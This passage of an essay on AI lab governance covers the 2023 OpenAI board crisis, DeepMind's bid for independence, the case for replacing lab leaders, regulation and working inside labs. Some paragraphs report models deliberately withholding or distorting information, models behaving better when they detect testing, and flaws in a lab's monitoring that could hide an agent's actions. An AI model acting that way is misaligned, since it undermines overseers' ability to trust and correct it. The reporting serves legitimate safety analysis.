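DeepMind's founders and Google apparently made a second arrangement before the sale. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from The Economist, that they had signed an agreement giving an ethics board control over AGI if DeepMind ever built it. His source considered the agreement legally solid. But the board members' names were secret, and the board would gain its power only when somebody decided that AGI had arrived. Until then, Google kept its ordinary rights as the owner.

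The founders then sought more independence for the whole lab. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told staff about their plans to separate from Google. According to the New York Times, Google responded by raising the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. The negotiations continued until spring 2021, when DeepMind's managers told employees that Google had ended the talks.

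Google had good commercial reasons to refuse. It had paid for the lab and was covering its large losses, and in 2019 its parent, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. An owner would be reluctant to fund research it could not control. In April 2023 Google instead merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined group. He gained more staff and computing power, but still worked for the company whose control he had tried to limit.

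### Why the legal right was not enough

At both OpenAI and DeepMind, the side that could continue the research without the other won. OpenAI's overseers had legal authority, but they lost because the people and companies the lab depended on were prepared to follow Altman. DeepMind's founders had a loyal staff, but they lost to Google because they had no legal right to take the lab with them and relied on Google for money and computers.

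A lab needs researchers who know how to build its models, investors who will pay for the next one, and a supplier of computing power. Microsoft could offer Altman all three. It had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and the chips to run it, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that Monday that Microsoft had the rights and the ability to carry on by itself. This let employees threaten to move almost the whole lab to Microsoft, when resigning would otherwise have meant starting again.

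The threat also weakened the safety argument for holding out. If the directors had refused to settle and 700 people had gone to Microsoft, Altman would have continued similar work with most of the same researchers, at a company with no nonprofit board above it. The directors would have overseen only the 70 or so people who stayed.

Sutskever recalled a meeting where executives argued that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that it could be consistent. Her reply shocked employees, but it follows from a mission to benefit humanity rather than to preserve a company. Sutskever agreed that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with the mission in extreme circumstances, but thought it definitely was not at the time. The staff were threatening to rebuild OpenAI elsewhere, so the directors could not have counted on its destruction to slow AI development for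 long.

The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. As an invented example, if an employee had $2 million of shares at that price and thought the company had a 95% chance of keeping its value with Altman and a 50% chance without him, his return would be worth $900,000 to her.

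Signing also became safer as more people signed, because a new chief executive could punish ten employees but could not dismiss 700. Once Altman looked likely to return, being one of the few who had refused was riskier than signing. So the number of signatures shows how much power the staff had, but not how many of them trusted Altman or thought the board was wrong. Sutskever signed although he had written the case for dismissing Altman.

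### What was peculiar to 2023

The process was amateurish partly by accident. Sutskever said it was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The labs' current boards include people who have run large companies and would be unlikely to misjudge such a situation so badly. The talks with Anthropic were also specific to that weekend, and a trillion-dollar competitor could not absorb OpenAI so casually now.

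The timing of the share sale was a coincidence, but the financial incentive for employees has grown. Anthropic's employees are very rich on paper, and the price of their shares can fall within minutes of an announcement. A public market helps in one respect, because once the restrictions on selling expire, employees will not depend on a single sale that a new chief executive might lose. But they would still be much poorer if the share price collapsed.

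One company would find it harder today to hire a whole lab's staff. OpenAI had about 770 employees in 2023, while Anthropic has 5,300 and buys computing power from several suppliers, none of which is known to have both the rights and the capacity that Microsoft had. But a dismissed chief executive would not need to take everyone. Losing a few dozen senior researchers might be enough to frighten investors, and other labs would compete to hire them. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders, so they would have a direct interest in who runs it.

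Boards are likely to act in secret again, because directors who expect a chief executive to fight back have a reason not to warn him. It is less clear why OpenAI's board explained so little once the decision was public, though this may be partly because the evidence came from Murati, who still had to work there. A future board relying on senior staff for evidence would have the same problem. After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which may make it easier for employees to raise concerns, but an anonymous complaint would do little to persuade 700 colleagues.

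In a podcast that came up at the trial, Altman said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". Toner and McCauley concluded in a 2024 essay in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and called for regulation. All three attribute the result mainly to the structure, but the directors could equally have lost a winnable fight because they prepared badly.

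### Whether better preparation would have worked

WilmerHale's criticisms suggest that the directors could have hired outside investigators before the vote instead of leaving that to their successors. They could also have spoken to the witnesses named in the memo and put the allegations to Altman. They could have suspended him during the investigation, which staff would have found easier to accept than his permanent removal. Finally, they could have agreed in advance with a successor to Altman on what to tell employees, promised to protect the share sale as far as they could, and told Microsoft before it had to choose a side in public.

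Murati's role is the best evidence that better preparation by the board might have mattered. She supplied the complaints, accepted Altman's job and then campaigned for his return. She may have thought him a bad manager and still believed that OpenAI would collapse without him. If the directors had asked her beforehand whether she would defend the dismissal to the staff, they would have learned either that they had a credible successor or that they should not go ahead. Shear's demand for evidence also suggests this. He had just taken the job and had no obvious reason to want Altman back, so a good explanation might have kept him on the board's side.

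Secrecy gained the board very little, since Altman organised his return in four days with no warning. The usual objection to more preparation is that it would have given him time to organise. Sutskever clearly feared this, and his majority depended on all four votes. A confidential investigation by outside lawyers would have carried some risk of a leak, but it would have given the directors something to show Murati, Shear, Microsoft and the staff.

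Better evidence still might not have been enough. Employees would have had to accept a large financial risk because their chief executive had told inconsistent stories to his executives and withheld information from his directors. Many people would see that as a reason to replace him without haste, but not as a reason to endanger the company. Preparation would have improved the board's chances, perhaps a great deal, but nobody can say that it would have made success likely.

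A board that acted after an event like the attack on Hugging Face would have a stronger case, because employees could see the danger and Microsoft would need to reassure its customers. But the board would still have to explain why the chief executive was responsible and why a replacement would handle the danger better.

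## Whether new leaders would be safer

The complaints against the labs' current leaders are serious, but they are not enough on their own to justify replacing those leaders, because a successor could be worse.

### The case for replacement

Altman's critics include people who worked closely with him and stopped trusting him. Among them are Amodei and the four who testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. In June, Amodei explained his departure from OpenAI by asking why anyone would argue with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). After OpenAI agreed a deal with Microsoft in 2019, some of Amodei's team thought Microsoft had gained more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them, according to Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, as recounted in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

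Amodei now competes with Altman, and The Decoder's timeline of their rift includes quarrels over control, credit and status as well as safety. But the distrust extends beyond Altman's rivals, and to executives other than Altman. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, describes the executives of the top AI companies, as of 2025, as too dishonest to make deals with. The accusation appears in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to the MIRI leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

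The people who would have to order a halt also have a lot to lose from one. Amodei has a fortune in Anthropic shares. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports that Altman owns no shares in OpenAI and now considers that a mistake because it confused people about his motives. But a leader can also want to be the person who builds superintelligence. Explaining in the same interview why people leave OpenAI to found rival labs, Altman said that many come to trust only themselves to build it because so much is at stake. The same feeling could keep someone at the head of a lab he ought to stop.

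Lab leaders also answer to very few people for a danger that would fall on everyone. They might accept a 5% risk of disaster that most people would refuse, because they would get far more of the fame and money than anyone else if things went well. Their defenders reply that leaders have every reason to be careful because they would die in the same catastrophe, but that doesn't cancel out the larger reward. Any successor would be in the same position, so this is a better argument for limiting the power of the job than for replacing the person who holds it.

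### Who would take over

Whether replacing a lab's leader would make the lab safer depends on who would take over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the present leader has a 30% chance of accepting a decisive halt, meaning that he would stop the lab's most capable system when stopping it would prevent a catastrophe. A successor chosen by investors would have a 10% chance, and one chosen by a safety-minded board would have a 50% chance.

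If the board's choice prevails with probability *p*, the average chance of a halt after dismissing the leader is 10 + 40*p* percent. This equals the present leader's 30% when *p* is one half, so dismissal makes a halt less likely if investors are more likely than the board to get their way.

The fight itself may drive researchers away, leave the lab for months with nobody who has the authority to make a hard decision, and let rivals pull ahead, which makes any new leader less willing to stop. But it may also slow the lab's next model, reveal through testimony how the lab treated safety, and make other chief executives more careful if they see one lose his job. The table shows how often the board's choice has to prevail if the fight, on balance, lowers any new leader's chance of accepting a halt.

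| Present leader's chance of accepting a halt | No net cost | Fight costs 4 points | Fight costs 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 45% | 87.5% | 97.5% | never worthwhile |

If the fight instead brought a net gain of 4 points, the board's choice would need to prevail only 40% of the time against a leader at 30%.

A dismissal can also fail, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. Suppose the old leader returns in a quarter of cases, with a friendlier board and only a 20% chance of accepting a halt. Even if the dismissal did no other harm, the board's choice would have to prevail in about 58% of the remaining cases for the attempt to be worthwhile.

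Replacing a lab's leader is most attractive where the leader worries least about existential risk, because a successor could hardly be worse. But nobody can dismiss Zuckerberg or Musk against his will. Independent directors have the power to remove only Altman and Amodei, who have both held back models in 2026, so a successor at either lab would have more room to be less cautious.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, directors rather than investors have the legal power to choose a successor, which suggests a high value for *p*. In practice, a successor also has to be acceptable to the staff and to the companies that supply money and chips, and those groups don't necessarily want more caution. Some of the talk of replacing Altman also comes from the financial world. In *I'd Be Shocked If Within a Year Sam Altman Is Still Running*, Liverance (2026) reports that Jordi Visser, a market analyst, said in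 June that he would be shocked if Altman still ran OpenAI within a year.

A change of leadership can be hard to sustain, as happened recently at Nvidia, whose chips much of the industry depends on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November 2026 after reports of affairs, including one with a suspected Chinese spy, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia*. The chief financial officer took over temporarily. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman On Jensen Huang* (2026) describes a petition for Huang's return with more than 150,000 signatures and an internal discussion with over 1,600 comments, several from employees who wanted him back. Large investors asked the board to reconsider. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), the market had fallen so far by 26 November that President Trump stepped in to reinstate him.

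In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz predicted that Nvidia's Huang would be difficult to replace, and claimed that Huang had deliberately made himself impossible to fire by keeping over 50 direct reports and no succession plan. The dispute had nothing to do with AI safety, and Nvidia isn't a frontier lab. But if a lab's board needs a successor whom staff and investors will accept, it may have to rule out the candidates most worried about existential risk.

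### How much a company depends on its leader

Economists have tried to measure whether companies behave differently under different managers. They studied investment and profits rather than safety, but if managers made no difference even to those, a new chief executive probably wouldn't change a lab much.

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed just over 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies, for at least three years at each. The sample covered about 600 companies between 1969 and 1999. They first measured how much of the variation in companies' decisions they could explain from each company's usual behaviour, its finances and the year. They then checked how much more they could explain by adding the identity of the managers.

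On average, knowing who the managers were explained more than four additional percentage points of the variation. The increase was 5 points for research spending and about 11 for the number of acquisitions. Managers at the 25th percentile made about half an acquisition a year fewer than expected, and those at the 75th made almost half an acquisition more. The companies averaged 0.7 acquisitions a year. The changes usually came after the manager arrived. When Bertrand and Schoar reran the analysis as if each manager had joined three years earlier, the pattern nearly disappeared.

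They warn that these figures do not measure a manager's effect on a company, because boards don't hire at random. A company that has already decided to grow by buying others may look for a chief executive who likes acquisitions.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce tried to avoid this problem by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans. *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011) includes their summary of the first version, which covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. They found no significant unusual change in growth, investment, debt or profitability after a chief executive died, fell ill or, in some of the analysis, retired naturally. The published version, *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013), did find unusually large changes after other departures, such as those a board brings about. The changes were larger when the board probably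 had more candidates to choose from.

If that is right, a company changes direction when the people choosing its leader want it to. Safety campaigners would probably achieve very little by forcing Altman out if they had no influence over who replaced him.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) found a larger role for the individual. It matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 and compared firms' results when their chief executives were and were not in hospital. A ten-day stay reduced investment and lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. The effect for other senior managers was about half as large. The result held for illnesses that stress doesn't cause, so it is unlikely that the firms' struggles had made their chief executives ill.

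The effect was larger in fast-growing firms, in industries with highly educated employees, and in firms with concentrated power, such as family firms and those with no board. Frontier labs fit the first two descriptions, and Meta and SpaceX fit the third. But Bennedsen and colleagues measured the effect of a leader's absence, not of a change of leader, so their result is better evidence of how a fight over leadership would hurt a lab than of how a more careful successor would help it.

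Gautam Mukunda, who taught at Harvard Business School, judges a leader's impact by comparing him with the person who would otherwise have had the job. His Leader Filtration Theory holds that organisations that spend years evaluating candidates end up with interchangeable ones. In *Do presidents need experience?*, an interview with Whitford and Elkind (2012), he gave the example of General Electric, which watched its managers for 20 to 25 years before picking a chief executive from about five finalists. He doubted that the four who lost could be very different from the winner.

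"Unfiltered" leaders reach the top without that scrutiny. In *Enter the Presidents*, a chapter of his book *Indispensable*, Mukunda predicts that they will have more impact and vary more in quality. He tested this by comparing historians' rankings of American presidents and British prime ministers with the leaders' earlier political experience. Unfiltered presidents were unusually common among both the highest- and lowest-ranked. His business examples, in the chapter *Beyond Politics*, are Jamie Dimon, who he thinks saved JPMorgan Chase, and Albert Dunlap, who destroyed the appliance maker Sunbeam. However, historians' rankings are matters of opinion, and there have been few presidents.

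By Mukunda's test, the founders who run labs are about as unfiltered as leaders get, since they started their companies instead of being promoted through them. They may therefore matter more than the executives in the American studies did. A successor promoted from within would probably be closer to the industry's average, which would make a lab safer if its founder was unusually reckless but less safe if the founder was unusually careful. The first real case is Google DeepMind, where Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded Demis Hassabis from within. There is no public evidence yet that the lab has become more or less cautious.

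In theory, the choice of leader might make a large difference at a lab. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, argue that managers in complex environments concentrate on what they already know best, so small differences in expertise can lead to very different decisions. But competition limits what any leader can do. Ordinary spending decisions recur every year, whereas a lab might have to decide on a decisive halt only once, so none of this research can supply the percentages in the example.

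Mukunda would gamble on an unfiltered leader when an organisation is desperate, or when its losses are limited and its possible gains are not, as in venture capital (*Gautam Mukunda of Harvard explains the secret to being a better leader*). Existential risk is the reverse of venture capital because the possible loss has no limit. Whether the situation is desperate depends on how dangerous the present course is, so someone who shares MIRI's view would reasonably take a gamble that someone expecting a 5% risk would refuse.

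### Anthropic as a replacement for OpenAI

The largest attempt to get better leaders was to start a new lab rather than have a board replace the leaders of an existing one. Amodei, who according to the Council on Foreign Relations helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister and other colleagues. They founded Anthropic the following year. He wanted to build a model people could trust more, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). If leaders who care more about safety would run a lab more safely, the difference should be visible at Anthropic.

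Anthropic's record suggests that new leaders would be safer in some respects. It scores best of the five labs on two of the three scorecards, it held back Mythos for about four months, and other companies copied its safety framework. Its supporters add that somebody was going to build these systems, and that warnings about extinction are more credible when they come from people at the frontier. The second benefit is limited because Altman and Hassabis were already giving such warnings.

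Altman offers another argument for having more labs. He told his interviewer in November that the world is better off with several AI efforts that take somewhat different approaches, because he fears one person, company or country having too much power over the rest. But Infobae also reports that he fears humans losing control of AI, and more competitors could make that more likely.

The argument that Anthropic sped up the race starts with its founders' beliefs. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* gives his conviction that larger models would keep getting better as a main reason for his departure. He did not leave out of concern that OpenAI's models were growing too large. Anthropic then raised billions of dollars from Amazon, Google and others, and OpenAI gained a competitor run by some of the people who knew its methods best.

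Founding Anthropic also took people worried about existential risk out of OpenAI. Had they stayed, they might have supported the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, when the board badly needed allies among the staff. Nobody can know whether they would have, or whether it would have made any difference.

Altman and Musk reasoned the same way about Google when they started OpenAI, and MIRI has heard from people who said that fear of Hassabis had forced them to start their own frontier companies. Musk and Ilya Sutskever later each founded another lab. Each new lab added people who thought they could do better, but the lab they distrusted kept operating. Anthropic failed as a way of replacing OpenAI's leadership, since Altman still runs OpenAI.

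Anthropic is more useful as evidence of how well-motivated leaders act under pressure. Its leaders accepted delays but dropped their promise to pause, which suggests that replacing a lab's leaders would make it somewhat more careful, but not enough to overcome strong competition.

It is still unknown whether that care outweighed the effect of speeding up rivals. Another lab founded for the same reason would be harder to justify, because it would still add a competitor and rivals have already adopted many of the practices it could teach them.

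### Closing a lab voluntarily

Some people in the safety field want a frontier lab to close rather than choose better executives. They want it to say publicly that it is closing because its work might kill everyone and nobody knows how to make it safe. Critics usually object that someone else would build the technology anyway. Supporters of closure answer that a company giving up hundreds of billions of dollars would shock politicians and the public, and might persuade other labs that an agreement to stop was possible.

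Closing the lab would end its safety research and its influence on rivals, and some of its skilled researchers and computing power would go to less careful companies. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the lab's good influence would raise the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that a binding law would lower it by 20. Closure would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such a law by more than 10 percentage points.

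If a lab with heavy losses closed because of existential risk, the public might not believe that was the reason, and many people would conclude that it had run out of money. OpenAI or Anthropic would be more convincing than a smaller company, but they also have more to give up, and Anthropic has just sold shares to investors who expect it to grow. A less drastic option would be for a lab to stop training more capable models and spend its income on safety research and on negotiating a wider halt. It could do much of that research on its existing models and keep most of its staff, though its income would shrink as rivals' models improved.

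Shutting down a lab depends on its leader even more than an ordinary delay does, so the option can't replace trust in the leader. Even outsiders who think it's too early for a lab to close could reasonably ask its leaders to publish the conditions under which they would close it. Amodei's promise to stop doesn't include these conditions.

### Laws that bind whoever leads

MIRI thinks any plan that requires Altman's agreement is probably the wrong one. It argues that he could not stop the race even if he wanted to. If he tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. If he somehow succeeded, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese lab DeepSeek or some other company or country would carry on.

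MIRI therefore wants governments to coordinate a worldwide halt. Governments would need advice from experts on making chips, building data centres and checking what other countries are doing, but they could get it without a lab leader's permission. MIRI does not count a proposal as a plan if the companies can still choose to go ahead.

MIRI's point about Microsoft now looks weaker, because OpenAI's investors cannot outvote its controlling foundation. The investors could still withhold money, and staff could still leave. MIRI's point about the other labs is stronger and does not depend on who runs OpenAI. Relying on particular people is also risky. MIRI said, with low confidence, that Hassabis was the least bad option for anyone who needed a lab leader's help, but he has since given up running his lab.

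The main reply is that executives who want regulation make it easier to pass. Legislators find it harder to dismiss a danger when the companies describe it themselves, and an industry that asks for rules is less likely to spend money defeating them. Altman has said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A less worried successor could stop supporting regulation.

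But the executives do not all want the same law. Reece (2026) observes in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei's November essay is mainly about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman's is about how much smarter than people it should become. A legislature could combine the two approaches, or opponents could use the disagreement as an excuse to wait.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, calls AI companies' requests for new rules "a ploy for regulatory capture" and wants the companies held liable under existing law, according to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026).

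MIRI's argument and the reply to it are compatible if legislators treat executives' support as useful but not necessary. They can accept Altman's help in passing a law while writing it so that it would still work if he changed his mind or lost his job. They should be most suspicious of provisions that leave an important judgement to the lab, such as whether its safeguards are good enough.

A law of this kind would also make the choice of successor less important. In the earlier example, the chance of accepting a halt was 30% for the present leader, 10% for the investors' choice and 50% for the board's. If a regulator had a 40% chance of imposing a halt when a leader refused, the chances of a halt would rise to 58%, 46% and 70%. The gap between the two successors would fall from 40 points to 24, and a halt would be more likely under the investors' choice than it was under the present leader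 without the law. The regulator would need its own information, because if it relied on the lab's account of the danger, it would tend to miss the cases that the leader missed.

Some laws already apply to a lab regardless of who leads it. California requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing employees who raise certain safety concerns. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's recent rate of sales, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, far more than California can impose for a violation. The older laws that California is using against OpenAI also apply. These laws mostly govern what a company must disclose, how it manages risk and what it pays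 for after harm occurs, not whether it may start training a more capable model.

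## Working with the labs as staff, adviser or evaluator

Binding laws are slow to pass and boards rarely overrule a chief executive, so many people who fear AI have tried to make the labs safer by working for them or testing their models as outsiders. They can do safety research, supply knowledge executives lack, persuade colleagues, threaten to leave, or report wrongdoing.

### Safety research and scarce knowledge

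Safety research inside a lab is worthwhile if it needs access that outsiders don't have, if the lab uses the results, and if it reduces the danger by more than it speeds the lab up. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a project that clearly met the first condition. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to train two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate at which the models deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information then fell from 13% to 0.4% for one and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the other.

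Apollo could not have retrained OpenAI's models by itself. The retrained models still had some serious failures, though, and they may have behaved better partly because they detected that they were being tested. A year later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor, so the problem was still unsolved.

Staff who understand a dangerous system best should have some influence over how the company uses it, as long as executives think they need that understanding. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He and Mikita Balesni also led an influential paper on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI fired both of them in autumn 2026, along with a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. An adviser or overseer with a formal vote, as Paul Christiano has on OpenAI's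 safety committee, is harder to ignore than an employee with the same knowledge.

### The staff letter

Persuasion works best when worried employees are numerous or senior, and when executives can do what they ask without losing ground to a rival. In July 2026, staff at the frontier labs tried persuasion on a large scale with a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to pace AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Wang, who signed the petition, guessed that its 1,386 signatories made up 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

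Two months later Amodei gave his essay almost the same title. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. A request from perhaps a tenth of the staff had become close to the official position of four labs. The petition probably made this easier, since a chief executive who wanted to slow down could see that many of his staff would back him.

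It is hard to say how much credit the petition deserves, though, because the attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei cited, happened the same month. The signatories also asked the government to act, which required no sacrifice from their employers at the time. Asking OpenAI to cancel a particular training run would have been a harder test of their influence.

### Threatening to leave, and leaving

A threat to resign carries weight if the lab would struggle to replace the people making it, if they act together, and if they name a condition for staying. OpenAI's employees met all three criteria in November 2023, when they forced the board to take Altman back. The safety researchers who left the following year were hard to replace, but they went one or two at a time.

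Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that eight people known for their safety concerns left OpenAI between February and May 2024. OpenAI dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Jan Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and gave up shares so he could criticise the company.

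The immediate result was bad for safety, because OpenAI shut down the Superalignment team. The turnover continued. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that John Schulman, the cofounder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic that August, and Lilian Weng, another safety leader, left in November. By April 2025 the head of the team preparing for catastrophic risks had moved to a healthcare project after less than a year. Researchers who join a rival can continue their work there, but the first lab loses people who might have objected to its decisions.

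The departures had some better effects. After Vox reported in May 2024 that former OpenAI employees could lose their shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most of them from their promises of silence. Two weeks after Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced their resignations, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, though it did not say that the resignations had prompted this. Altman was a member at first, but the committee can now halt a release. Kokotajlo later led *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might escape human control.

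Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had its main effect outside the company. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that it caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside the AI field. Amodei called for a slower pace the same month, but he gave other reasons, and Anthropic stayed in the race that Coxon had resigned to avoid taking part in. Resigning seems more useful for informing the public than for changing an employer's mind, and an employee can do it only once.

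### Reporting wrongdoing

An employee who reports wrongdoing needs something definite to report, someone with the power to act on it, and protection from retaliation. Reporting partly worked in 2022, when an employee told OpenAI's directors about an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, but the test had already begun.

The firings of 2026 suggest that protection is weak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), the nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face attack. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had heard that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

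OpenAI replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also alluded to a further breach of trust but did not describe it. OpenAI has published nothing that would let anyone check its account, though an employer may have legal reasons to withhold such details. A company that lets outsiders in also has to be able to punish real leaks.

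Whoever is right, the firings make it riskier for the remaining staff to speak frankly to an outside investigator. The three made this point in a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, including the Safety and Security Committee, and asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. California's 2025 law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to officials or to certain people within the company, but not those who report them to a nonprofit such as METR.

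### Whether to take a job at a lab

The usual argument for joining a lab is that if a worried person turns the job down, someone less worried will take it. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* applies this even to jobs making models more capable. He argues that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so each worried employee makes the others a little more worried. He also thinks colleagues may take an engineer's fears more seriously than those of a safety researcher, whose job is to worry about risk.

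This argument is stronger the more easily the lab can fill the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer adds 10 units of risk by speeding the lab up, and that a worried engineer removes 2 by influencing colleagues. If an equally able but unworried engineer would always take the job otherwise, joining lowers the risk by 2 units. If the job would otherwise stay empty a quarter of the time, turning it down adds 7.5 units on average and taking it adds 8, so joining slightly raises the risk. With these numbers, joining lowers the risk only if the lab would otherwise fill the job more than 80% of the time.

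Labs pay their best researchers very large sums, which suggests that those people are hard to replace. The argument is therefore weakest for the people the labs want most. It is stronger for safety researchers, because their work speeds the lab up less.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris argues that a few concerned staff could do useful safety work even without a good leader or a careful company. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. He imagines a rushed lab that mostly ignores the danger of misaligned AI but employs ten people who take it seriously. They have little money or influence, so any measure they introduce has to be cheap, use little computing power and give their colleagues almost no trouble, or the company will reverse it. They could still gather evidence of danger, install some safeguards and do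 alignment research.

The Superalignment team's shortage of chips supports the point about cost. Some evidence also suggests that a very small group can find useful things to fix. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks. The two researchers found several weaknesses in its monitoring system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their visit began on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, when its managers had an unusually strong reason to listen, so ten employees whom nobody had asked for advice might get less done.

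One argument against joining a lab is that working there distorts people's judgment. In *Debate*, on the forum LessWrong, Ben and Lawrence argued the question after drawing sides at random, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion. Lawrence, arguing against joining, said that money and social pressure prevent clear thinking, and that some good ideas, such as a pause in AI development, become unthinkable. He said people who hope to gain power and use it later always find a reason to wait. He made an exception for researchers who need secret model weights or a lab's computing power, have real academic freedom, and are immune to peer pressure and money, but he thought there were almost none.

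Ben, arguing for, listed four reasons that might justify a job:

- a concrete plan for preventing the catastrophe, where even a 10% chance of success would be enough
- a willingness to rise within the company and quit publicly when it does something especially bad
- a position senior enough to warn the public from
- keeping some power in the hands of people who oppose extinction, which he was reluctant to endorse and would limit to a handful of very influential people

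He conceded that most well-meaning people overestimate their ability to resist corruption. Lawrence granted that the exceptions were possible in principle, but guessed that fewer than ten of the thousands of people who had cited safety when they joined a lab fitted any of them.

Ben also suggested that, as a precaution, a new employee could publish in advance what would make her quit, and meet every quarter with three trusted outsiders, any two of whom could require her to leave. Lawrence doubted that people would accept this or that a lab would hire them if they did. But an applicant would lose little by proposing it, and would learn something about the lab if it refused.

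The evidence on whether lab staff come to share their employers' views is mixed. The July petition shows that some staff will speak out despite their pay. But most of the signatories presumably kept working on the models whose development they wanted the government to slow down. Staff may keep their opinions about the danger and still become unable to imagine leaving.

Ellen objects even to safety jobs. He thinks safety researchers cannot keep up with the growing complexity of the systems other engineers build, and that techniques for understanding or aligning a model often help the company sell it. Managers under competitive pressure can move a researcher to commercial work. A visible safety team also makes the lab look responsible to recruits, politicians and customers.

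He replies that the replacement argument considers each applicant separately. If organisations that advise idealistic people stopped recommending the labs and said why, a whole community would hear that something was wrong, and he would accept less talented people filling the jobs. This is a reasonable point about institutions, whose public withdrawal of support can have effects that one person's refusal cannot, but it is much less help to an individual deciding alone.

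Ellen was criticising 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and lists jobs at the labs. One of its writers replied that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers, though its article on the subject urged "an enormous amount of care". Ellen answered that people click from the job board straight to an application without reading the article. In July 2024, after the departures from OpenAI, the job board's manager wrote that 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in the company and now listed only OpenAI's security and direct safety roles. The arguments support roughly that policy. They make a fairly good case for safety work that needs a lab's models, but a poor one for helping to build better models in the hope of gaining influence.

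### Outside testers before the embedded programmes

Evaluators avoid some of these problems because their careers and savings don't depend on one lab's success. Their work can change a lab's conduct if they see the important evidence and can report it to someone who can act.

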